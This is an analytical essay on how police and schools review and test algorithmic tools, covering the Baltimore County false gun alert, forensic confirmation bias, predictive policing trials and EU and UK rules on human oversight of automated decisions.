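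Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
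| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

IBTimes UK reported that many of the officers had drawn their guns. The officers made Allen and his friends kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, but the official timeline and the complaint both put it about 15 minutes before the police arrived.

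The three reviewers had what they needed to overturn the output, since they could see the picture and had the authority to cancel, and they took two minutes. They didn't need to know why the software was wrong, and the reason is still unclear. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the state's inspector general for education blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand.

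But 15 people had received the alert, 10 of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report. Most were supposed to treat it as information only. The principal opened the link in her text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that a user who did this on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed it only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

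The students' lawyer gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. He says the principal overrode the cancellation, and asks whether she had the authority to. The students also claim in their suit that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

If the principal missed the cancellation message, the fault lay largely in how the system delivered it. If she saw it and went ahead, the three reviewers' decision to cancel didn't bind the people who could call the police. Either way, the cancellation closed the alert in Omnilert's software but not on the principal's phone, and the officers who drove to the school were responding to a colleague's report of an armed person.

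Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, had defended the system a few days after the incident by saying that "humans have to verify" its alerts (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). Humans had verified this alert correctly, so her defence was true but did not explain what went wrong. This is an example of the false security that Green describes. It is also a problem for his proposed experiments, because these three reviewers would probably have done well in a test of whether people can tell a bag of crisps from a gun. An experiment would have had to include the principal, the school's police officer and the dispatcher to find the failure.

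According to the complaint, Omnilert gave the alert a 90% confidence rating. The inspector general reported that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. If other alerts carried similar ratings, 90% can't have meant a 90% chance of a dangerous gunman. In their suit, the students interpret the inspector general's figure as a false positive rate of over 99%. That may be slightly too high, since an alert about a gun on a police officer's belt would be correct but need no response. Someone who knew either figure would have had good reason to wait for the reviewers.

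The school system responded with retraining and reminders. More training was reasonable, because nobody produced attendance logs and the inspector general could not confirm that administrators had received the original training. But it still relies on a worried principal remembering the procedure. Stanley describes how American bomber crews in the Second World War crashed while landing because the levers for the wheels and the wing flaps looked identical. Engineers largely solved the problem by giving the handles different shapes. Similarly, the link in an old alert could open a page marked "cancelled", and a dispatcher could check the alert's status before sending anyone. The inspector general recommended something close to the first idea, that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app, where everyone would see them in the same format.

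### Looking at the evidence before the answer

The Kenwood reviewers saw the software's answer first, but it didn't mislead them because the picture was clear enough. When a face is blurred, knowing the software's answer can change what a reviewer sees. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In one fingerprint study, examiners often abandoned a match they had made themselves after hearing that an earlier match had been a mistake.

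In 2004, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, over the Madrid train bombings. A computer search had picked out his fingerprint as one of 20 that resembled a print found on a bag of detonators. Spanish police traced the print to another man. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI's examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. After seeing similarities between the two prints, they identified further details in the blurred print from the bag that were not there.

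Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, recommends a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), he explains that an examiner should always study the evidence from the crime before she sees the suspect's material. She writes down the features she can make out in the blurred print before she sees anyone's fingerprints. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (2022) adds that the procedure limits how far she may change these notes later and requires her to document every change.

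An expanded version sets the order in which the examiner sees everything else in the file. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), she should begin with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias her. In Dror's police example, a detective watches the camera footage before reading the witness statements.

A face match could be reviewed the same way. A reviewer would first look at the surveillance image alone, note whether the ears, hairline and any scars are visible, and decide whether the image is good enough to compare. She would then see the candidates in random order, without their scores or ranks, and record her opinion of each. She would learn the software's ranking, the suspect's criminal record and what the detective on the case believes only after recording those opinions.

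*The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror and three colleagues, 2012) supports hiding the software's ranking from fingerprint examiners. The researchers inserted 3,680 candidate lists from a fingerprint database into the normal work of 23 examiners, after changing the position of the true match in each list. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the right print appeared further down. An examiner who knows that the software puts its best candidate first may stop looking too soon. The ranking still contains useful information, which she can consider after making her own comparison.

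The reviewer could also compare the surveillance image with the suspect's face and several faces of people known to be innocent. The 2022 review describes this kind of evidence line-up for forensic examiners. If the reviewer often picks innocent faces, her confidence that the suspect matches is weak evidence.

These procedures were designed for laboratories, where one person can withhold information from another. They suit a specialist unit running a face search overnight much better than an officer using an app on the street. They also help less with a risk score, because there is no single piece of evidence to look at first. A reviewer could read a man's file and write down her own estimate of his risk, but she might then cling to it. The Dutch officers whom Selten and colleagues tested trusted advice more when it agreed with their own judgment. It may be safer for her to record specific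 facts first, such as which arrests led to a conviction, and leave her overall opinion until later.

### Do prompts and explanations help?

Asking people to decide before they see an algorithm's answer is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

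Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation. However, they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a police force that surveyed its officers might drop the design that works best.

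In a later study, closer to policing, 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing techniques did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and that they were particularly ineffective for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. A prompt can make someone pause, but the pause may not help her judge the recommendation. It is fairly easy to judge whether a meal contains too much bread, but even an expert may not know whether a patient will become violent.

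Green also cites studies in which explanations led people to trust a model's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In another experiment he cites, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, and those who could see how it worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

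In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Anyone can see that a drawn route is wrong if it crosses a wall, but checking a paragraph that describes the route is hardly easier than solving the maze.

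Police software could show officers the evidence they need to check its outputs. If a plate reader displays the photograph next to its reading, an officer can quickly see that it has confused an 8 with a B. A risk score could come with the list of arrests behind it, including how each one ended, so that an officer would notice an acquittal or an arrest that was actually the man's brother's. The officer still couldn't tell whether the man's risk was 20% or 30%. No one has an explanation that would make that easy to check, and prompts won't supply one either.

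### When a second piece of evidence adds little

A reviewer who can't judge an output directly can look for other evidence, but that evidence may not be independent of the output. In a hypothetical case, a face match leaves a 10% chance that a man committed a robbery. Police put him in a line-up because of the match, and the witness picks him out.

Suppose software picks out a man because he looks like the robber, and he has a 10% chance of being guilty before a witness identifies him. If witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, the identification is six times as likely if he is guilty. The odds of guilt then rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a 40% chance. But a witness may pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. In that case, the identification is only one and a half times as likely if he is guilty, and the chance rises to about 14%.

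Phone records are different. Looking like a robber doesn't make a man's phone more likely to be near the robbery.

| Evidence found after the match | How often, if he is guilty | How often, if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Witness picks him, ordinary resemblance | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Witness picks him, lookalike | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Phone was near the scene, national search | 80% | 1% | 90% |
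| Phone was near the scene, local search | 80% | 20% | 31% |

The last row shows that location records can lose their value too. If police searched only photographs of people from the neighbourhood, many innocent candidates would have been close by anyway. In the national search, records placing his phone elsewhere would lower the chance of guilt to about 2%. A witness not picking him from the line-up would lower it much less, because witnesses fail to pick the real culprit 40% of the time.

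Police could make the line-up more informative by filling it with other lookalikes. If that reduced the chance of a witness picking an innocent suspect to 10% and a guilty one to 45%, an identification would raise the probability that the suspect is guilty to 33%. The fillers would have to be people who could not have committed the robbery, so taking them from the software's candidate list would be a mistake, since one of the other candidates might be the robber.

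A corroboration rule therefore needs to distinguish these kinds of evidence. If it required only some evidence besides the match, both the 14% case and the 90% case would pass.

### Why counting overrides is misleading

Managers who want to know whether their reviewers are helping can most easily count how often they disagree with the software. Some of the guidance that Green surveyed treats frequent agreement as a warning sign. But an override rate, like the 95% acceptance rate for Spain's risk scores, doesn't show whether officers changed the right outputs. Random overrides can do harm. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 face matches are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 50 matches, one carefully and the other at random.

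| | Wrong matches rejected | Correct matches rejected | Mistakes left after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Random reviewer | 5 | 45 | 140 |

The reviewer who overrides at random leaves more mistakes than having no reviewer would. If wrongly accepting a match and wrongly rejecting one matter equally, a reviewer helps only when more than half of her overrides are right. Police may reasonably decide that they don't matter equally, because wrongly rejecting a match loses a lead, while wrongly accepting one may put an innocent person in jail. If one wrongly accepted match counts as much as ten lost leads, the random reviewer is almost exactly as good as having no reviewer. A force that set a target for the number of overrides would reward her as much as her careful colleague.

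To tell them apart, someone has to know which matches were wrong. Police often can't learn this from ordinary casework, since they may never find out whether a match that a reviewer rejected was correct. One solution is to plant test errors. Airport security does this by adding fake images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A police force could similarly mix test pairs of photographs into a reviewer's real matches, some known to show different people and some known to show the same person.

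If a reviewer rejects 40 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. The police force also has to count how many correct pairs she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of gun alerts in Baltimore County have a similar problem, because almost every alert they see is harmless. A test there would need to include realistic images of guns to check that reviewers haven't started cancelling alerts out of habit.

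The test cases have to resemble real mistakes. Axon offers police forces a version of this idea in Draft One, which writes police reports from body camera audio. The software can insert nonsense into a draft that the officer must find and remove. Stanley regards this as an admission that officers don't always read the drafts, and says that the safeguards are of dubious use and that forces often leave them off. An officer who skims a draft can spot an absurd sentence but miss a plausible one that attributes a threat to the wrong man. Planting plausible errors would be a better test but a riskier one, because any that the officer missed could end up in evidence unless the software removed them afterwards.

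A planted gun alert carries a greater risk. Under Kenwood High School's arrangements, it would have gone to 15 people, and one of them might still have called the police after it was cancelled. Testers would have to send it only to the reviewers.

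## How can a police force find out that its algorithm is wrong?

Planted errors show whether a reviewer notices mistakes that are visible in a single case, but some mistakes are visible only across many cases. Suppose 400 people each have a risk score of 30%, and half live east of a river and half live west of it. Over the next 18 months, 40 of the 200 people in the east are involved in a shooting, and 80 of the 200 in the west. Across the city the model is calibrated, because 120 out of 400 is 30%. But it overstates the risk in the east, where the rate was 20%, and understates it in the west, where the rate was 40%.

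A police force has to test the whole system to find errors like this, because a reviewer could read all 400 files and find nothing to overturn. The fault appears only when somebody counts the outcomes on each side of the river. The gap between the two sides is too large to be luck, since chance would typically move the share in a group of 200 by only about three percentage points.

### Does the software beat a simple map?

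The easiest test is to record the software's forecasts in advance and later compare them with the crimes that happened. Recording them in advance stops the designers from adjusting the model to fit the results. The test also needs a simple baseline, such as a map of last year's crime, because crime clusters so strongly that almost any method beats chance.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of this kind in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a human analyst separately predicted where crime would occur in each 12-hour shift, marking 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres. The researchers scored forecasts that officers had not received, so patrols in the boxes could not affect the result. Afterwards they worked out which boxes would have been chosen from a plain map of the previous seven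 days' crime.

| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm did better than its rivals in all three places, but a map of seven days' crime is a weak rival. Southwest had about eight of the relevant crimes a day, so a week's map would show about 56 crimes across roughly 1,500 squares. Most squares with any crime would have had just one, so the map would give little basis for ranking them.

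The algorithm used a full year of data. On average, 97% of its boxes in Southwest were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. A map of the past year's crime would also change slowly. Mohler and colleagues reported results for maps of crime from the last three and seven days but not for a map of the full year, so their test can't show how much the earthquake formula added.

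Tests like this are inexpensive and harmless when they concern places. They are harder to justify for risk scores, because a researcher who locked away a list of women at high risk of attack could not warn any of them. The researcher could instead run the model on old cases, using only what the police knew at the time. Gaps in police records affect both kinds of test, and neither can show whether acting on a forecast helps.

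### Fewer than 100 hits in 23,631 predictions

In the best-known count of PredPol's correct predictions, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, Sankin and Mattu checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported to the police, a success rate of under 0.5%.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted only predictions for places that no officer had visited, because a patrol may prevent the predicted crime. But officers may have chosen to visit the places they thought most dangerous. In that case, the count covered places where crime was less likely, which made the software look less accurate than it was.

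A low hit rate is normal for rare events in small squares, so it doesn't by itself show that the software was terrible, as the headline in The Markup said. In the Southwest test, about 99% of the algorithm's 4,680 boxes were empty, but it caught 46 crimes, nearly five times as many as random boxes would have caught. Judging Plainfield's result requires knowing how often boxes from a simple map would have been right. If they would have been right 0.1% of the time, the software was useful, but if the rate is 0.4%, the town paid for very little improvement.

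Successful patrols also lower the hit rate, so a high rate does not mean that crime has fallen. If 1,000 boxes would contain ten burglaries without police and patrols prevent five, the hit rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, and the software looks half as accurate as it would if the patrols had prevented none.

In Southwest, 4.7% of crimes occurred inside the algorithm's boxes when officers did not have its map, compared with 3.9% when they did. Patrols that prevented some crime would cause a drop like this, but the drop is small enough to be chance.

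### Three randomised trials

A randomised trial can test whether crime fell because of the software. Researchers randomly choose which days or districts get it, so that other influences on crime tend to even out. The three main trials each made a different comparison.

| Trial | What it compared | Size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | Algorithm's boxes with an analyst's boxes | 510 days in three divisions | Estimated falls of 7.4% and 3.5%, a gap that could be chance |
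| Shreveport, 2012 | Forecast map with ordinary hotspot map | Six districts | No detectable difference |
| Philadelphia, 2015 | Three ways of using forecasts with normal policing | 20 districts | Less property crime with marked cars, but not statistically significant |

#### Los Angeles

The figure of 7.4% did not come from comparing algorithm days with analyst days. Mohler and colleagues instead fitted a line to the data:

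crimes in a day = the division's usual level + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

On algorithm days β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58, or 7.4%, compared with a hypothetical week in which nobody patrolled the boxes. On analyst days β was −0.00047. The difference between the two values is 0.00051, with a standard error of about 0.00067, so the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

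Another problem with this method is that the researchers chose the maps at random but did not randomize how long officers patrolled. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time, and they probably had less time on days with many crimes to attend. Days with more patrol time could therefore have less crime even if the patrols prevented none.

Because days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analyst, a simpler comparison is to count the crimes on each kind of day. Foothill had 346 burglaries and car crimes on 62 days with the algorithm and 347 on 62 days with the analyst. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The algorithm may still have had an advantage of a few per cent, which samples this small could easily fail to show.

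Official summaries leave out much of this. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' predictions. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a database of policing research, rates the approach "Effective". A police chief who read only these summaries would believe that the software had prevented more crime than her analysts had.

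#### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in the next month in each 400-by-400-foot square. Three districts received maps of the high-risk squares, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups could pay officers overtime to patrol the places on their maps.

RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more when police used the forecasts. It offered three possible explanations. Six districts may have been too few to reveal an effect, the police may not have carried out the plan properly, or the forecasts may have added little to what officers could learn from an ordinary map.

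The police had departed from the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant for agreeing on tactics, and the monthly hours spent on the programme fell by more than 60%. In the first four months, property crime in two of the three forecast districts fell by a statistically significant 35% compared with their controls. That advantage did not last once the effort dropped, and the third district showed no significant change. A vendor could truthfully quote the 35% without mentioning the later months or the third district.

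The districts that used the forecasts spent 6% to 10% less than the others. RAND counts this as a saving only by assuming that both groups would have worked in much the same way without the forecasts.

The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* lists lessons for later trials, including checking how much a forecast map and a hotspot map differ in where they send officers. If the two maps mostly mark the same squares, even a very large trial would find little difference between them, and a force could discover that before spending anything on a trial.

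#### Philadelphia

Philadelphia tested software called HunchLab, which picked three 500-by-500-foot squares in each district. In five districts, officers knew about the squares and went there when they could. Five others had a marked police car dedicated to the squares, five had an unmarked car, and five carried on as normal without the software. The property crime phase covered one eight-hour shift a day for 90 days.

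Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, report that property crime occurred in the squares on 3.3% of days in the control districts (about 15 of 450) and 1.3% in the marked car districts (about six of 450). The marked car figure was 60% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The National Institute of Justice's *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* reports a 31% reduction by another measure, the expected number of crimes.

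Taylor and Ratcliffe then calculated the trial's statistical power, which is the chance that it would detect an effect of this size if the effect were real. They also asked what would have improved it. (The pope in their title visited Philadelphia that year and interrupted the experiment.)

| Design | Chance of detecting a 60% fall |
| --- | --- |
| As carried out | 14% |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 14% |
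| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of five | 24% |
| 23 districts in each group instead of five | 32% |
| Squares with five times the area | 36% |
| Squares with ten times the area | 63% |
| Squares with 15 times the area | 85% |

Only the last design passes 80%, the usual target. It assumes that patrols would be just as effective over the larger area, and it would expose many more residents to police attention. A force that wants small, precise forecasts may therefore be unable to prove that they work.

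Even a significant result in Philadelphia would not have shown that the algorithm was good. The control districts had no dedicated car, so the trial can't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of an extra patrol. A car assigned to three squares from last year's crime map might have done as well.

CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)* concludes that the programme did not have its intended effects, and reports that violent crime was significantly higher, by 56%, in the districts where officers were only told about the squares. This difference may be due to chance, because violent crimes are very rare in such small areas and the trial made six comparisons (three ways of using the forecasts, for two kinds of crime). If the software had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant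 result.

The evidence has not become much clearer since. In 2018, the National Academies judged that there were too few rigorous studies to draw firm conclusions about the software or the tactics used with it. In July 2026, the R Street Institute still described the results of forecasting where crime will occur as mixed and advised agencies to confirm that their tools work.

### Looking where the software doesn't point

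None of these trials was designed to find the crimes that patrols miss because the software sends them elsewhere. A police force could look for those crimes by assigning a small share of patrols at random. If officers discover as many offences per visit on random patrols as in flagged squares, the software is not helping them find crime.

Suppose a force sends 50 of its 1,000 monthly patrols to random squares. After a year it has 600 random visits. If officers find an offence on 12 of them, the estimated rate is 2%, give or take about 1.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether flagged squares are worse if their rate is 10%, but not if it is 2.5%.

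Random patrols take up officers' time, mostly in squares with almost no crime. Mohler and colleagues cite research in which random patrols had a negligible effect on crime. Residents of a quiet street may also object to police attention that nothing on their street justifies. Officers should therefore limit the method to patrolling randomly chosen streets, and shouldn't stop or search randomly chosen people to improve a data set.

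Victim surveys, which don't depend on patrols or on calls to the police, can show that a district with few police records has plenty of crime. But they are expensive and too coarse to check a single box. If 2% of households suffer a burglary each year, a survey of 1,000 households will find about 20 victims, and chance could easily make that 12 or 28. A force could compare large districts this way, perhaps every year or two. Interviewers would also have to ask about painful experiences, and some victims will not answer.

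Emergency calls are cheaper to collect than surveys, and officers on patrol don't generate them. But *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* warns that calls have biases too. In Delhi, for example, wealthier and better-educated residents may be more likely to call and to give details that the police can use. Calls and surveys are most useful together, because they miss different people.

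### What a log has to record

To trace an error, a force needs a log of each output as the officer saw it, along with the software version, the data it used, any override, what officers did and what happened next, including when nothing happened. An analyst could then find everyone affected by a faulty version, or see that one unit accepts far more wrong matches than another.

Few forces seem to have logs good enough for this. Al-Sibai reports in *Study Finds That Police “Crime Predicting” AI Fails Miserably at Predicting Crimes* that Plainfield was the only one of 38 police departments willing to supply the data needed for the count. Another department gave The Markup two days of patrol records, and the rest said that they had none or that the records weren't public. In Los Angeles, the police had used PredPol for more than seven years when an internal audit in 2019 found too little data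 to tell whether the software had helped to reduce crime.

Storing the data is fairly cheap, but recording outcomes takes officers' time on every shift. A log of face searches or risk scores also contains sensitive information about people who may have done nothing wrong, so the force has to limit who can read it and how long it keeps names.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than officers?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can be tested more thoroughly than an officer's judgment. An officer who stops a man may hide her reasons or not know them. An investigator can examine an algorithm's data and the goal its designers chose, and can run the same case again with one fact changed.

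Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of this kind of testing, gives a good example of its power. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a test of Retorio, a program that assesses job applicants on video. Retorio scored the same video much higher when testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. No one could run that test on a human interviewer, who would remember the candidate from the first viewing.

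Changing software can also be easier than changing people. British police altered the Harm Assessment Risk Tool after critics said it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. A new version can change every later score at once, while retraining thousands of officers takes years and may not work. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) summarises Mullainathan's view that if people cannot stop discriminating, it might be better to give algorithms more power.

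The same uniformity produces what Adensamer and Klausner call wholesale bias, and repairing the software does not undo earlier visits and arrests. Investigators also need access to the algorithm. Kleinberg and his co-authors made their argument conditional on rules that would let outsiders examine its data and design. PredPol's customers could not inspect its code, so in practice they could more easily ask an officer for her reasons than find out how the software made a prediction.

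Researchers can test a system that learns from the actions it causes by freezing one version and rerunning it, much as Lum and Isaac did with PredPol's published method. Matias and Wright therefore go too far when they claim that nobody can test such systems for bias because the systems reflect the behaviour around them like a mirror. But the result of such a test applies only to that version and the data used. It can't show how the system will behave after officers have responded to it for a year.

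Narayanan's main objection would apply even with full access. He argues that a model's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed audits for bias, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the software predicts who will do the job well.

What happened in Shreveport supports his argument. The same model supplied maps to two police commands, which used them differently. One sent out cars with two officers, who did not answer routine calls and asked residents about property crime. The other used single officers, who also answered calls and concentrated on truancy and drugs. Rerunning the model would not have revealed this difference, which mattered a great deal to people living in the red squares. The Los Angeles police found a similar problem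 in Operation LASER, a program that ranked people as "chronic offenders." They ended it after a 2019 audit showed that officers had applied it inconsistently.

Kleinberg and his co-authors are right when the fault is in the model and somebody has the power to change the software. The force must also have kept the version and data behind each output, and the data on outcomes must come from a source other than its patrols. A face recognition program that misidentifies members of one group too often could meet these conditions. Narayanan is right when the harm comes from what officers do with an output, or when people disagree about whether police should be making the prediction. In Shreveport, for example, officers could not have learned from a better calibrated model whether to look for burglars or truants.

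An algorithm is easier to correct than an officer only if the force has paid for the logs and access needed to correct it. Without them, the algorithm may be harder to correct, because a supervisor can at least ask an officer what she was thinking.

### Who should test, and when to switch a system off

Someone who neither sells the software nor depends on it should choose the baseline, the test period and the main measure of success. A city auditor or a university team could do this. The Los Angeles researchers included PredPol's two co-founders and three members of its board of advisers. They disclosed these ties, which are a good reason for a second team to repeat the work but don't make the results false.

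A second team can repeat a test only if the first publishes at least the software version, the date the forecasts became final, the baseline, the number of hits and misses, the patrol time, and results for each type of crime and each district. The force should publish failed tests too, but it should keep names and victims' exact addresses private.

The Markup has published the code and data for its Plainfield count, so anyone can rerun it. Some of the data from the Philadelphia trial are available through ICPSR, a research archive, but the mapping files are not. A researcher would need location data of that kind to test whether a simpler map would have highlighted the same squares.

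The force should also decide before the test which results will make it suspend the system. A rule that requires proof of harm would almost never lead to a suspension, because small trials detect harm as poorly as they detect benefits. Instead, permission to use the software should expire after a fixed period unless a test has shown that it beats the simple alternative.

For a place forecast, such a rule could require the software to catch a quarter more crimes than last year's map. In a city with 8,000 relevant crimes during the test, the map might catch 320 and the software 400, a gap about three times as large as chance would typically produce. In a town with 400 crimes, the map would catch 16 and the software 20, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Small forces would have to pool their results or use the free map.

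A police force should suspend a system without waiting for a trial if it cannot say which version produced an output, or if it finds that corrupted data has reached the scores. In either case it has no basis for relying on the results. If the force wrongly arrests someone after a face match, it should make no further arrests from that kind of search until somebody has checked the earlier cases for the same mistake.

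A single bad statistic may be a false alarm. A force that runs a test every month with a 5% false alarm rate has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could pause the system after the first alarm, repeat the test on new data, and end the programme if the result is the same. Matias and Wright think a ban is appropriate when a system's harms strongly outweigh its benefits and nobody has found an effective way to manage them.

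Suspending a system that protects people can also lead to deaths. If Spain switched off VioGén because its scores were badly calibrated, officers would still have to decide which women needed protection that night. A force therefore needs a fallback tested in advance, such as an older questionnaire or an assessment by a specialist. For a burglary forecast, last year's burglary map would be enough.

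## What does the law require of human review?

Few laws require police to test their software in the ways described so far. Most legal rules cover what must happen before or after police act on a single output. They may require that a person take part in the decision, that this person be able to disagree with the software, that police find independent evidence, that the suspect learn about the output, or that someone be able to undo the result. A law can require one of these without the others.

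A hypothetical arrest makes the differences easier to see. A man robs a pharmacy with a knife, and a camera above the counter records his face. Police software searches a gallery of old arrest photographs and puts a man called Daniel at the top of its list. A detective thinks the two faces look alike and shows the pharmacist a photo line-up that includes Daniel. The pharmacist picks him out, and the detective arrests him. But Daniel was at a wedding 100 miles away at the time of the robbery.

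### A person somewhere in the decision

The least demanding rules only ban fully automated decisions. Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2018, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National law can allow exceptions, but must then give the person at least a right to human intervention.

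This hardly helps Daniel, because the software did not decide alone. A detective looked at the pictures and chose to arrest him. People with risk scores may have a better argument. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But that case concerned general data protection law, so someone with a police risk score could use it only as an analogy.

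Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned police from using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person from data about them. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

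If a witness had seen a man leaving a burgled house, for example, a detective could use software to help assess his involvement, but she could not use a score computed only from his age, address and debts to predict that he would become a burglar. Harder cases will depend on the word "solely". If an analyst reads the file and adds an opinion, as analysts did in Pasco County, a police force can argue that the prediction is no longer based solely on profiling. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places. It also doesn't cover Daniel's face match, because that is a claim about who committed a past crime.

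Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a police decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". An officer who approved every match within seconds would probably fail this test, although the Act doesn't define "meaningful" precisely.

The same Act gave police more freedom to automate decisions. Previously, they needed specific legal authority for any significant decision that a machine made alone. They now need such authority, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as the biometric data in a face match. For other automated decisions, they must tell the person and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Police can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation, but an officer must then reconsider the decision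 as soon as reasonably practicable.

### A reviewer who can say no

Article 14 of the AI Act sets more detailed requirements for human review of "high-risk" systems, which include searches like the one that found Daniel. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, and disregard, override or reverse those outputs. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires a police force that uses such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

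At least two such people would have to confirm Daniel's match separately before police acted on it. The benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 4%. But Daniel looks like the robber, so two careful reviewers could easily make the same mistake. EU or national law can exempt police from the two-person rule on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate.

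None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new start date for this group of high-risk systems is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Articles 14 and 26. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already on the market into compliance. The ban on predictions in Article 5 stayed in force.

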